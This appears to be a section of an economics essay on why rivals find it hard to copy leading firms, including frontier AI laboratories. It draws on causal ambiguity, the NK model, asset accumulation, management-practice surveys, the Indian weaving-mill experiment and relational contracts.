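The training trick might be a better rule for setting how far each training step adjusts the weights. An engineer can explain it over a drink, and by some accounts this happens. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) is an interview with Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, who host a podcast on AI engineering. Wang thought that ideas travelled between the laboratories mostly through staff who changed jobs and through people who had studied or worked together and talked at San Francisco parties. He thought good ideas would always leak out of so small a community. He and Fanelli were well-connected outsiders, so this is informed hearsay, and it can't include the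 secrets that didn't leak. Even a trick of this kind may not help every rival, because its value can depend on the other choices made with it (interdependence).

A training codebase is the software that runs a training job, from feeding in the data to restarting after failures. A thief can copy it in an afternoon, as with a secret, but it is full of assumptions about one laboratory's chips, network and data formats, and the reasons for them are often known only to the people who wrote it. Wang described the infrastructure for very large models as "a collection of hard-won expertise" in managing clusters, possibly specific to one set-up such as the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. Fanelli guessed that OpenAI had achieved its GPT-4 results through sound engineering that compounded, and that rivals had researchers as good but perhaps not the same talent for infrastructure, though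 he added that this is hard to tell from the outside. A stolen codebase would probably save a competent rival some months of work, and the saving would shrink as the rival's own system diverged from the original.

The log of failed experiments is closer to a secret than it seems. It is long, but each entry is a short finding such as "we tried this at that scale and it didn't help". A rival could read it and cancel planned experiments the same week, which might save a lot of computing power, since failed experiments use so much. But the log doesn't show which failures to believe. Some ideas fail because of a bug, or because the model was too small for them to work, and the people who ran the experiments often remember which results they doubted. The entries also become less useful when the field changes its methods, because a list of ways to improve one architecture is little help with the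 next.

The habit of testing changes one at a time is the hardest of the five to classify, because anyone can describe it in a sentence. Suppose ten researchers each propose a change to the training method. A hurried team puts all ten into the next model, sees an improvement, and keeps them all, including the three that did harm. A careful team runs a small baseline and ten variants, and keeps only the changes that help. It should then test those changes together, since they may interfere with one another. Every laboratory knows this, but to do it week after week, a team needs software that makes runs comparable, computing power that nobody diverts to more urgent work, managers who will wait for the results, and researchers who will report that their own idea failed. Researchers will do this only if they trust that it won't count against them, and economists call this kind of unwritten understanding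 a relational contract. Someone who leaves can describe the habit to a new employer, where it is at first only a nominal routine in Winter's sense. If the team keeps the habit, it will still be useful after every current technique is obsolete, so it depreciates much more slowly than the codebase or the log.

Model weights are a product, rather than a secret finding or organizational capital. Stealing them is more like stealing a loaf than a recipe, except that the thief can copy the loaf without limit. Wang pointed out that a user also needs the code that matches the weights, and can only sometimes reconstruct it from them. The user also needs chips, and Fanelli guessed that a lack of them would have limited someone who obtained GPT-4 to perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 customers. He compared the theft to the Soviet Union's experience with Western semiconductors, when it could copy much of the end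 product but struggled to copy the process behind it, and so soon fell behind again. GPT-4 had finished training about two years before the interview appeared, so a thief at that point would have gained a model that its owner was already working to replace. The thief would get everything the model can do, including any help it can give with research, but would have to steal again to get the next model.

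## Why rivals fail to copy what they can see

Rivals can learn a lot about a leading firm without stealing anything. They can buy its products, walk through its shops, read what its engineers publish and talk to its customers. Gibbons and Henderson sort the reasons why better practices nonetheless spread slowly into four groups:

- Perception: managers don't know that they are behind.
- Inspiration: they know it, but not what to do about it.
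- Motivation: they know what to do, but have too little reason to do it.
- Implementation: they know what to do and try hard, but can't get the organization to do it.

Frontier laboratories probably know when they are behind and want to catch up. Public test scores show them roughly where they stand, and they can lose customers and investors if they fall behind. If they fail to copy one another, it is more likely because they don't know what to do or can't do it.

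### When nobody knows what made the winner good

*Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) explains lasting gaps by causal ambiguity, meaning that an entrant can see that a firm is efficient but not which of its features make it so. The model works like the one in Syverson's survey. Newcomers pay a fee, draw a level of productivity at random and leave if it is too low, and entry continues until the expected profit from entering only just covers the fee. Lippman and Rumelt add causal ambiguity as the reason the draw is random, so the success of earlier entrants doesn't improve the next draw. *Why Do Firms Differ?* (Klein, 2012) reproduces a summary by the strategy researcher Peter Zemsky, who points out that the survivors earn unusually high profits on average although a newcomer can expect none.

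Suppose opening a bakery costs 30. One new bakery in four finds a method that earns it 120 over its life, and the other three close at once and earn nothing. The expected return is 30, the same as the cost, so outsiders have no reason to enter even though the survivor earns four times what it paid. If newcomers could see why its method worked, each would earn 120 for 30, and they would keep opening bakeries until the price of bread fell enough to remove the difference.

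The model gives this result even when every firm is too small to affect the price and large firms have no cost advantage. Davis (2016), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Uncertain Imitability*, describes how high profits keep outsiders away, because outsiders take them as a sign that the survivors have something hard to imitate. Klein also mentions that the strategy researcher Jay Barney concluded from similar reasoning in 1986 that superior performance must be due to luck.

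Causal ambiguity protects a leader's profits better than it protects its lead, because a rival can keep trying until it finds the good method. In the bakery example, this would take four tries on average, at a total cost of 120. That is exactly what the method is worth, so the rival would gain the method but no profit. A government or very rich company that wanted the capability for its own sake could pay for eight tries at once and have a 90 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

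In AI, the counterpart of the draw is a large training run. A laboratory commits most of the money before it knows how good the model will be, and outsiders see only the result. The laboratory may not know what caused the result either, since it often changes the data, architecture and training procedure between models. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) cites research on this kind of ambiguity inside firms and concludes that a successful firm can't simply publish what makes it work.

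Unlike most firms, laboratories can test the effect of a single change by training a small model twice, with and without it, and comparing the two. A bakery, for example, can't repeat last year with a different oven. This should make causal ambiguity lower in AI than in most industries, at least for effects that show up in small models. Some effects may appear only at full size, and no laboratory can afford to repeat its largest run for every change.

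A laboratory also gets a new draw with each new model. If the draws were pure luck, the leader would change at random from one generation to the next, as in the first process that Baily and colleagues considered for factories. A laboratory that led through several generations would need some other advantage. The direct evidence of causal ambiguity in AI is weak. Fanelli, the podcast host who credited OpenAI's engineering for GPT-4, said that it was hard to tell from the outside, which could be due to causal ambiguity or to ordinary secrecy.

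### Why a nearly correct copy can be much worse

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, asked whether complexity alone could defeat a rival that sees everything the leader does and makes only occasional mistakes in copying it. His model left out the barriers that economists usually study, such as scarce resources or threats of retaliation, and varied only the number of elements in a strategy and how much they interact.

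The standard way to represent this is the NK model, which came into management research from the work of the biologist Stuart Kauffman. A firm makes N yes-or-no choices. Each choice makes a contribution c to performance that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other choices. Performance is the average:

F = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

A computer draws a random contribution for each choice, one for every combination of its own setting and the settings of the K other choices that affect it. K measures how interdependent the choices are. If K is 0, each choice has a best setting whatever the firm does elsewhere, and if K is N − 1, each choice's contribution depends on all the others.

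Here is an invented example with three choices that all affect one another:

| Overnight dough | Stone oven | Baking all day | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.40 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.48 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.42 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.44 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

The leading bakery does all three things and scores 0.90. A rival that does none of them scores 0.50 and is on a local peak, meaning that any single change would lower its score even though a much better combination exists. If it copies two of the leader's three choices, it scores 0.60, 0.42 or 0.44, depending on which two, so two of the three pairs leave it worse off than copying nothing.

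Local peaks multiply quickly as K rises. With K at 0 there is only one, and a firm that keeps making small improvements will reach it. With K at N − 1, each combination has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a peak, because it must score higher than all N of its neighbours. Twenty choices allow about a million combinations, so there are about 50,000 peaks on average. Checking every combination also soon becomes impractical. Fifty choices allow about 10^15 combinations, and testing one per second would take some 36 million years. Rivkin showed that finding the best combination is intractable in the formal computer science sense, so no known method avoids this growth in search time in general. Rivals have to rely on rules of thumb or on learning from the leader. In his model, firms that improved step by step soon got stuck on low peaks, and firms that tried to copy a high performer's whole strategy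 performed much worse if they made small errors.

Porter (1996), in *What is Strategy*, describes the copying problem with arithmetic. A rival with a 0.9 chance of matching any one activity has a 0.81 chance of matching two and a 0.66 chance of matching four. At 95 per cent accuracy per choice, a rival copies three choices correctly 86 per cent of the time (0.95^3), but fifty only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95^50).

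How much the mistakes cost depends on K. A rival that copies fifty choices at 95 per cent accuracy makes two or three mistakes on average. If the choices are independent, it loses only what those two or three were worth and keeps about 95 per cent of the value. If they are interdependent, each mistake also disturbs the choices around it. A choice makes the same contribution in the copy as in the original only if the rival got that choice right and also the K choices that affect it. The probability of this is

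accuracy^(K + 1)

| K (other choices affecting each one) | Contributions preserved at 95% accuracy | Contributions preserved at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 57% | 90% |
| 20 | 34% | 81% |
| 49 | 8% | 61% |

A copying error reduces the contributions it disturbs to an average level, not to zero, so these percentages are roughly the share of the leader's advantage over an average firm that the copy keeps. The loss is catastrophic only when nearly every choice depends on nearly every other. With five links per choice, a rival that is 95 per cent accurate keeps about three-quarters of the advantage. The table also assumes that the rival makes its mistakes independently and never repairs them, though a competent rival would repair some.

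Porter's main example of a failed partial copy is Continental Lite, the low-cost service that Continental Airlines modelled on Southwest Airlines. Southwest served no meals, assigned no seats, didn't transfer baggage to other airlines and flew only Boeing 737s, and together these choices let it turn a plane round at the gate in 15 minutes. Continental Lite's planes left late from congested airports and waited for transferred baggage. The service drew a thousand complaints a day about late and cancelled flights, the airline lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the chief executive lost his job. Anyone could watch how Southwest operated, but Continental was also still running a full-service airline, and the conflict between the two caused some of the damage. For example, Continental cut travel agents' commissions on all its flights because it couldn't afford the normal rate on the cheap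 ones. A new airline would not have had this problem, so the case is better evidence that choices interact than that outsiders can't copy them.

Interdependence also makes it harder for a firm to copy its own success, though less so than for a rival. Rivkin's *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001) compares a firm repeating its success in a new setting with a rival imitating it from outside. Both find simple strategies easy to copy and very intricate ones hard. In between, the firm can often succeed where the rival fails, as long as the firm knows more about the original. The same arithmetic shows why. Suppose the firm gets each choice right 99 per cent of the time and the rival 90 per cent, so that both usually succeed when there is only one choice to copy. If 25 choices must all be right, the firm succeeds 78 per cent of the time and the rival 7 per cent. With 300 choices, the firm succeeds 5 per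 cent of the time and the rival practically never.

A laboratory might copy itself when a team scales up its own recipe for a larger model. If an informant tells a rival enough to raise its accuracy on each of 25 choices from 90 to 97 per cent, the rival's chance of a perfect copy rises from 7 to 47 per cent. A leak of a small part of what a laboratory knows can therefore be very valuable, even if most of the laboratory's advantage lies in how the parts fit together.

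Training a large model involves interdependent choices. How much to adjust the weights at each step depends on how many examples the model sees in that step, and the best way to split the work depends on the chips and the network between them. But some techniques work well in many settings, like the architectural change that both EleutherAI and Google used. If training involves N choices, and each depends on K others, K is probably neither 0 nor N − 1, and outsiders can't easily measure it. Laboratories also have a reason to keep K low, since teams can work in parallel only if their parts are fairly separate. That separation makes each part easier for a rival to copy.

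Interdependence also weakens the case for testing changes one at a time, since this can leave a laboratory stuck at a local optimum. If a laboratory has tuned everything around one architecture, a better architecture may look worse in its first trial because all the other settings suit the old one. The laboratory would have to change many things together and retune them. A follower that has put less work into tuning the old design would lose less by switching.

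### Learning from a whole field

Followers have better prospects in Almirall and Tucci's simulation, published in September 2026, than in Rivkin's model. In the simulation, a hundred firms work on NK problems with 32, 48, 64 or 96 choices. Each firm first improves by itself, one choice at a time, until it is stuck, and then takes something from outside.

A firm may copy part of what the best of ten neighbouring firms does, reproducing each choice with a probability of 30 per cent. Or it may use a catalogue. In every round, a community publishes the bundles of choices that at least two of the industry's ten best firms share. A firm can adopt a bundle blindly, or it can work out what each of five bundles would be worth given its other choices and adopt the best one only if it helps. All firms have the same allowance of moves.

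Evaluating bundles from the catalogue before adopting them was the single best method in 51 of the 69 settings. Adopting them blindly was never the single best method, and it was no better than copying a neighbour blindly. When interdependence was highest, evaluating the bundles first raised the best solution found by 0.022 to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with blind copying of a neighbour. This added 42 per cent to blind copying's gain over working alone when there were 32 choices, and 93 per cent when there were 96.

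Most of the gain came from evaluation. At the highest interdependence, firms that evaluated parts of one successful neighbour's choices did about as well as firms that evaluated bundles from the catalogue. The catalogue mattered more as problems grew, because it supplied 27 to 41 distinct candidates and one neighbour supplied only about three. Evaluating a neighbour's choices was the best method in 31 per cent of settings with 32 choices, and in 6 to 8 per cent of settings with more choices.

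These results are compatible with Rivkin's, because blind copying does badly in both. A follower can instead test the leader's choices and keep those that work in its own setting. In the simulation, the advantage of testing first grew as choices became more interdependent.

Almirall and Tucci's simulation leaves out several things that would matter for a follower. They compared ways of imitating across a population of firms with random starting points, so they did not measure how quickly a follower closes the gap to an established leader. In their main version, evaluation costs nothing and is perfectly accurate, and the problem never changes. They mention young AI companies that build on published research as an illustration, but say that the model does not represent the AI industry.

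AI companies can use small training runs to evaluate the ideas in research papers, shared software and public test results. These runs use computing power and are an imperfect guide to large ones. In the simulation, firms that judged candidates by a signal with a correlation of 0.5 to the true value kept about half the advantage, and firms whose signal was unrelated to it kept almost none. Firms that couldn't evaluate at all gained nothing when others did. If AI works similarly, published research mostly helps companies with enough computing power to test it, and a newcomer with few chips would benefit much less.

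A catalogue also needs to include failures. Almirall and Tucci found that a community that looked only at the ten best firms, all of which performed well, could not tell which of their shared habits mattered. It had to compare firms with and without a habit across the whole industry. Firms usually publicise their successes but seldom their failures, so a laboratory's private log of failed experiments may be worth more to it than its length suggests.

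### Know-how that money cannot hurry

A firm could know exactly what its rival has and still need years to build the same thing. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, start from the fact that firms cannot buy some important assets and have to accumulate them. Their picture, according to a summary by BINUS Business School, is a bathtub. The water in the tub is the stock, a firm controls only what flows in, and it can't change the level at once. They name five features that make a stock hard to imitate. One is causal ambiguity, and these are the others:

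- Time compression diseconomies: building the stock faster costs disproportionately more.
- Asset mass efficiencies: a firm that already has a large stock can add to it more easily.
- Interconnectedness: adding to one stock depends on having another.
- Asset erosion: the stock decays unless the firm maintains it.

Asset erosion is depreciation under another name. To see what time compression does, suppose that the yearly cost of building know-how rises with the p-th power of the speed. A firm that wants a stock S in T years then pays

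total cost = T × (S/T)^p

If the exponent p is 2, halving the time doubles the total cost. If p is 3.2, the value Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou chose for their model, halving the time multiplies the cost by 4.6, and doing the work in a quarter of the time multiplies it by 21. A rich enough rival can still pay, so this kind of barrier slows rivals without excluding them.

Some stocks of organizational capital seem to take a minimum time to build. An entry on time compression in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* lists three characteristics of accumulation that make it costly to speed up: its productivity, its cycle time, and limits on how much a firm can absorb. Cycle time has the clearest counterpart in AI. Suppose that a large training run takes three months and that a laboratory designs each run using the results of the last. Four generations then take a year, whatever the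 budget. A rival with ten times the money can run ten designs at once, but none of them can draw on the others' results.

This holds only if each firm has to learn the lessons itself, and in order. A follower that reads about the third generation can skip the first two. It may also find a substitute for the stock. Dierickx and Cool count substitution as a threat alongside imitation, and distillation may substitute for some of what laboratories learn.

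Limits on absorption are clearest when a firm tries to expand a team. Winter (1995), in *Four Rs of Profitability*, contrasts information, which is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy, with ordinary labour, which a firm needs more of whenever it produces more. The skills of a practised team fall in between, because the team holds valuable information that the firm can't copy as easily. New members have to learn from people who already have the skills, sometimes from what Winter calls a "template team", and teaching them takes time away from current work.

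Suppose that twenty people at a laboratory know how to keep its largest training jobs running, and that each spends a quarter of the week for six months teaching twenty others. The laboratory loses the equivalent of five experts' full-time work for half a year. A rival with no such team has no one to do the teaching unless it hires people who have done the work elsewhere.

The little evidence on laboratories suggests that the minimum time to copy a rival is short for those who start with experienced people. The main example is Anthropic, which started quickly with a team from OpenAI, though models were smaller then and the infrastructure presumably simpler. This fits Winter's account, in which a group that already has the skills can rebuild the routine much faster than one that has to discover it. The example doesn't show how long a company without such people would have taken.

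A barrier to copying doesn't have to be profitable. *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, a reply to Dierickx and Cool, argues that economists can analyse an accumulated asset as they would a purchase, by asking what it cost to build. A laboratory can be months ahead of its rivals even if it spends more on accumulating know-how than the know-how earns.

### Copying between units of one company

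Copying can fail even between units with the same owner, like the 41 kitchens of the food division. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied the difficulty of such transfers, which he called stickiness, using 271 observations of 122 transfers of best practice in eight companies. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he defined a transfer of best practice as replicating a practice that some part of the organization already performs in a superior way.

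He analysed the data with canonical correlation, a method that takes two groups of variables and finds the weighted combination of each that correlates most strongly with the other. Here it relates possible obstacles to signs of difficulty. Managers usually blame motivation, on the view that people guard their methods or resent those of others. Szulanski found that the major barriers had to do with knowledge:

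- The recipient lacked absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use new knowledge, which depends on what the recipient already knows.
- Causal ambiguity: people did not know exactly why the practice worked.
- The relationship between the source and the recipient was arduous.

As with the kitchens, secrecy between competitors can't explain why the transfers were difficult. The results are correlations, though, and a transfer that is going badly will sour a relationship, so an arduous relationship may be a result of a difficult transfer as well as a cause.

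Some transfers fail late, when people are gradually making the new practice part of their routine. Difficulties at this stage, which Szulanski called integration, can lead them to abandon the practice and return to their old methods.

Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, studied 122 internal transfers (perhaps the same ones) and found that adapting a practice to local conditions made it significantly harder to transfer across borders. This fits the NK model, in which changing a few elements disturbs the rest. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that firms do best when they check outside ideas against their own situation. The two findings may be compatible, since Almirall and Tucci's firms rejected any bundle that didn't help, while a subsidiary told to adopt a practice may have to adapt it whether or not it fits.

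In a laboratory, the equivalent would be one team taking over another team's training method. Szulanski's three obstacles apply to rivals too, probably with more force. A company that has never trained a large model lacks absorptive capacity. A spy has an especially arduous relationship with the source, because he can't ask the engineers why they chose a certain setting. But Szulanski's companies were not AI laboratories, and much of a laboratory's work is in software, which a company can transfer exactly. To test the parallel, a researcher would have to follow training methods as they moved between teams inside a laboratory and compare how long the teams took to get the same results.

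### Published recipes and open code

Some laboratories publish their models' weights with a technical report on how they trained them, and a few research groups also release the code, the data and the records of the training run. These releases seem to remove causal ambiguity, and they are a strong objection to treating AI like the airline business. A rival can copy everything in a file exactly, so it doesn't face a one-in-twenty chance of error that compounds over fifty elements.

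A laboratory's advantage depends on what its published reports leave out. Reports usually describe the architecture and many of the training settings in detail, but they are often much vaguer about the data, and most say little about failed experiments. Suppose a recipe has 50 interdependent choices, the laboratory publishes 45 of them exactly, and a rival has a 60 per cent chance of guessing each of the other five. The rival's chance of getting all of them right is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent, roughly the same as if it had copied all 50 from observation with 95 per cent accuracy on each. How much a publication helps therefore depends less on its length than on whether the missing choices interact with the others and how hard they are to guess, and a release with complete data and code leaves nothing to guess.

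Even a complete recipe leaves out the reasons for its choices. A rival could find out which of fifty choices matter by removing them one at a time, which takes fifty runs. Finding out which pairs interact would take up to 1,225 more (50 × 49 / 2). If a small run uses a thousandth of the compute of a full one, the fifty runs use 5 per cent of a full run's compute, and testing all the pairs uses more than a full run's. A rival that only wants the same model can skip this work, and if the weights are public it needn't train anything. The reasons matter when its chips or data are different, or when it wants to build something better. Rivkin thought his model could explain why some strategies keep their advantage even when they are open to public scrutiny and competitors have adopted many of their ingredients.

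If ambiguity about the recipe were the main barrier, a complete release should let any competent company with enough chips match the released model in about the time one training run takes. If know-how were the main barrier, companies with the same files and chips would still get different results, especially when they tried to improve on the release. Comparing several such companies would separate the two explanations. EleutherAI's model is only a partial test because it was much smaller than the leading ones.

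Laboratories also choose what they publish. A company may release a recipe because it no longer expects to gain from keeping it private, or because it is behind and hopes others will build on its work. A follower that reproduces such a release perfectly has caught up only with the model in the report, and the leader's current recipe may contain choices that no report describes.

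## Management practices and unwritten agreements

Factories have had published recipes for far longer than AI laboratories have. Textbooks and business schools teach how to control inventory and track defects, and consultants will set up the systems for a fee. If similar firms still differ widely in how well they do these things, secrecy can't be the main reason. Economists have also scored such practices and, in one case, changed them in an experiment.

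### Scoring management

A management practice is a regular way of setting targets, monitoring work, or rewarding and moving people. The economist Nicholas Bloom and various co-authors have measured such practices, mainly through two surveys. *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Bloom, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) describes the World Management Survey, in which interviewers telephone plant managers and score 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The managers don't know they are being scored, and the interviewers don't know how well the firm is doing. The survey has covered over 11,000 firms in 34 countries.

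*What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) reports the other survey, which covers American factories. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau, which sent plants 16 questions and could legally require answers. About 35,000 plants replied for 2010 and again for 2015. One question asks how the plant promotes managers, with answers from "mainly on factors other than performance and ability" (such as family connections) to "solely on performance and ability". Each answer earns between 0 and 1, and a plant's score is the average. The mean was 0.615. About 18 per cent of plants scored 0.75 or more, and 27 per cent less than 0.5.

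About 40 per cent of the variation in scores was between plants of the same firm, so the 41 kitchens with one owner were not unusual. Some of the variation within firms may be sensible, because different practices may suit different places and industries. Larger firms had more of it, largely because their plants were in more places and industries.

Firms do pass on part of what they know. Bloom and colleagues found that when a better-managed firm buys a plant, the plant's management score, productivity and sales rise. They model management as a mixture of head-office ability, which all the firm's plants share, and local practices, which each plant must build through spending on things like training.

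The difference in Census management scores between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles accounts for about 22 per cent of the corresponding gap in productivity. That is about as much as research spending and almost twice as much as information technology. Bloom and colleagues could explain only about 44 per cent of the gap with technology, workers' skills and management together.

"Accounts for" describes a statistical association here, not a cause. A plant that is already profitable can afford a personnel department and a tracking system. A gifted manager may introduce the practices and also raise output in ways that surveys don't measure. The Census researchers found that plants improved when their scores rose, and that plants with higher scores outperformed others in the same firm. These results rule out some alternative explanations, but not the possibility that a new manager changed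 the practices and everything else at the same time.

In a study that Gibbons and Henderson describe, Ichniowski and colleagues sorted steel finishing lines into four systems, from traditional management to a full set of practices that included teams, incentive pay, training and job security. Lines with the full set were 6.7 per cent more productive than traditional ones. Lines that moved from the traditional system to one of the two intermediate ones gained 2.5 or 3.5 per cent, so fixed features of a line can't explain the whole difference. But managers chose when to change, and may have done so when other things were also improving. Only choosing at random which firms change would remove this doubt.

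### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, ran that lottery near Mumbai. They identified 66 textile firms with 100 to 1,000 employees in two towns, and a large international consultancy offered them free help. Thirty-four were interested, and 17 agreed to commit senior managers' time. These 17 firms were family-owned, averaged about 270 employees, and ran 28 cotton-weaving plants in total.

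The researchers then randomly assigned the firms to two groups. In both, consultants spent a month examining a plant and gave its managers a detailed analysis with recommendations. In the treatment group, they stayed another four months to help carry out the recommendations. The control group got only the analysis and, later, light advice in return for data.

The consultants concentrated on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, covering factory operations, quality, stocks, personnel, and sales and orders. The practices included maintaining the looms regularly, recording why machines broke down, and keeping the factory floor tidy. Before the experiment, 93 per cent of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29 per cent monitored them daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of acting on the records.

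*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports both the original results and a return visit in 2017. Output in the treatment firms rose by 9.4 per cent relative to the control firms. Total factor productivity rose more, by 16.6 per cent, because the plants also held less stock and needed less labour to mend faulty cloth. The 2011 paper had put the productivity gain at 11 per cent. The estimated extra profit was $325,000 per plant per year, roughly doubling the plants' earlier profit. At commercial rates, the consulting would have cost a firm perhaps $250,000, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

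The table gives the average share of the 38 practices that the plants used:

| Plants | Before | End of the experiment | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and four months of help | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Analysis only | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The control plants, which had a written account of their problems and how to fix them, raised their score by 12 points, while the plants with hands-on help raised theirs by 35. This is close to a direct test of whether an advantage can be transferred in writing. Written advice alone produced about a third of the larger gain. The rest came from consultants who worked beside the managers, adapted each procedure to the mill, and won over owners who had doubted that any of it would work.

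Much of a gap in practices can therefore close in months. The treatment plants adopted nearly half of the standard practices they had been missing, and they gained from doing so even though the set was incomplete, unlike the bakery that copies two of the leader's three choices. Either these practices must have been fairly independent of one another, or the consultants must have known which ones to introduce first. This is the strongest evidence that rivals can copy a well-run firm.

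The experiment covered only 17 firms, all of them volunteers, although the researchers used statistical tests designed for small samples. The mills also moved from poor management to something more ordinary. Measured in logarithms, their 16.6 per cent gain is only about a tenth of the fivefold gap that Hsieh and Klenow found between good and bad plants in India. The experiment doesn't show how long an ordinary firm would need to match the best one, and there might be no consultants who could install the best firm's methods.

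### What lasted, and why the mills had not acted before

The consultants returned to all 17 firms in 2017. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted and lost 40 per cent of the original rise in their average score, equivalent to about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, half of the improvement would remain after 11 years. The control plants had lost two-thirds of their smaller rise, about 13 per cent a year. Both annual rates are lower than the 15 and 40 per cent that economists assume for organizational capital in general. But weaving changes slowly, and the share of practices still in use does not measure their value.

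Plants were more likely to drop a practice if the plant manager had changed, if the directors had become busier, or if few other firms used it. The first finding complicates the idea that organizational capital survives staff turnover. A daily quality meeting belongs to the plant in the sense that nobody can hold it alone, but it may stop when the one person who insists on it leaves.

By 2017 the practices had spread to the treatment firms' other plants, which scored close to the plants that had had the consultants. Few had demonstrably spread to other firms in the study. The researchers estimated that worker productivity was 35 per cent higher in the treatment firms than in the control group after eight years. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of business support, gives 26.7 per cent from the published version, measured as looms per employee. Both figures are weaker evidence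 than the original result, because the team could no longer afford to collect weekly output data, and a mill with more looms per worker may not weave more cloth from the same inputs.

These owners could have doubled their profits years earlier. Bloom and colleagues concluded that they hadn't done so mostly because they lacked information. Many had never heard of some of the practices. Others knew of them but didn't believe they would help, and several said their quality was as good as that of other local firms and so needed no special control. Of the 66 firms the consultants approached, 49 declined free help or never took it up, usually saying that they didn't need it or that it would take too much of senior managers' time.

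The mill owners faced the first two of the four obstacles that Gibbons and Henderson list. They didn't know that they were behind, or didn't know what to do about it. Their motivation was also somewhat weak, because new firms found it hard to enter the industry and good ones found it hard to grow, so a badly run mill could survive. In the wider surveys, firms that report many competitors score better than firms that report few, which suggests that competition provides some of the missing incentive. The fourth obstacle, failing to carry out a plan that everybody accepts, mattered less in the mills because the consultants helped carry out the changes.

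Gibbons and Henderson focus mostly on the fourth obstacle. They argue that organizations can't simply adopt many valuable practices, because these depend on promises between managers and staff that nobody can write into a contract.

### Promises that no court could enforce

Every worker on Toyota's production line can pull the andon cord, a rope that calls a supervisor. If the supervisor can't solve the problem quickly, the whole line may stop, at enormous cost. Any car company can install a cord, but workers have to judge what counts as a problem, and they will pull it only if they believe that nobody will punish them for it. The company has to believe that they won't pull it to get a rest. No formal contract could list the right occasions, so the system depends on a relational contract, an unwritten agreement that holds only because both sides value the relationship.

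Economists model unwritten agreements as a repeated game between a worker and a company. In each round the worker decides whether to trust the company. If he does, the company either honours his trust and gets C, or betrays it and gets D. If he doesn't, the company gets P. In any single round the company gains most from betrayal and least from distrust, so D > C > P. If the game had only one round, the company would cheat, and the worker, expecting this, would not trust it.

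When the game has no fixed end, the worker can trust until the company cheats and then never again. Cheating gains the company D − C once and costs it C − P in every later round. If r is the rate at which it discounts the future, that loss is worth (C − P)/r today, so it keeps its word as long as

D − C < (C − P) / r

Suppose the company earns 100 a year when workers use the cord honestly. It could earn 180 in one year by breaking its promise not to punish anyone who stops the line, but then nobody would pull the cord and the company would earn 60 a year. Breaking the promise gains 80 now and loses 40 in each later year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the later losses have a present value of 400, so the company keeps its promise. It would break the promise only at a rate above 50 per cent.

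Few companies discount the future that heavily, but expecting a relationship to end soon has the same effect. If there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a reorganization will end existing agreements, the lost cooperation is worth only 70 today, and cheating becomes the better choice. With these numbers, the promise fails once the yearly chance of an ending passes about 27 per cent. A company that often replaces its managers may therefore be unable to keep agreements that a stable company keeps easily, even if both know the same management practices. Good outside offers have a similar effect, because they reduce what each side would lose if the relationship ended.

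Gibbons and Henderson call this the problem of credibility, and distinguish it from the problem of clarity, which is whether one side can understand what the other has promised. Their example of a clarity problem is the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which bought the American investment bank First Boston. For two years all investment banks did badly, and First Boston's bankers accepted low bonuses. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its competitors, and Credit Suisse raised bonuses, though they were still lower than at other banks. The bankers said the rule had always been to match the market, while the Swiss said it had been to pay for performance. Both rules had led to low bonuses in the first two years, so neither side had noticed the disagreement.

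Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, handled a similar disagreement better. Its workers earned piece rates plus a discretionary bonus that usually came to about half of their pay. In 1992 the Cleveland plant had an excellent year, but expansion abroad caused the company as a whole to lose $46 million. Until then, nobody had needed to specify whether the bonus depended on the plant's profit or the company's. The workers understood it to depend on the plant's, and Lincoln's managers accepted this, paying $52 million in bonuses and taking on debt. When the managers asked for help the next year, the workers gave up holidays and weekends, and the plant went from using about 75 per cent of its capacity to nearly all of it. This is the company's own account, but it is hard to see how a rival could have gotten the same response just by offering money.

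Laboratory experiments isolate the problem of clarity by giving both players the same interests, so that neither has a reason to cheat. In one by Weber and Camerer, a player described one of 16 office pictures over the telephone, and a partner had to find it quickly. In a similar experiment, players could send each other only a few abstract symbols. Each pair developed its own shorthand, and some pairs took longer than others. A new partner would have had to learn the shorthand from the start.

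Similar firms can also end up with different agreements by luck. In a model by Sylvain Chassang, a boss doesn't know which of a worker's possible actions are productive, and even a productive action sometimes yields nothing. To discourage idleness, the boss has to withhold investment for a while after a failure, unless the worker was doing something that has already succeeded. Trying new things therefore risks a pause in investment, and once the pair has found something that works tolerably, they may do best to stop looking. Two firms with identical staff and opportunities can settle on different methods because different opportunities happened to come up first. The follower in this model might gain a lot from being told which action works, even though there is no secret for it to steal.

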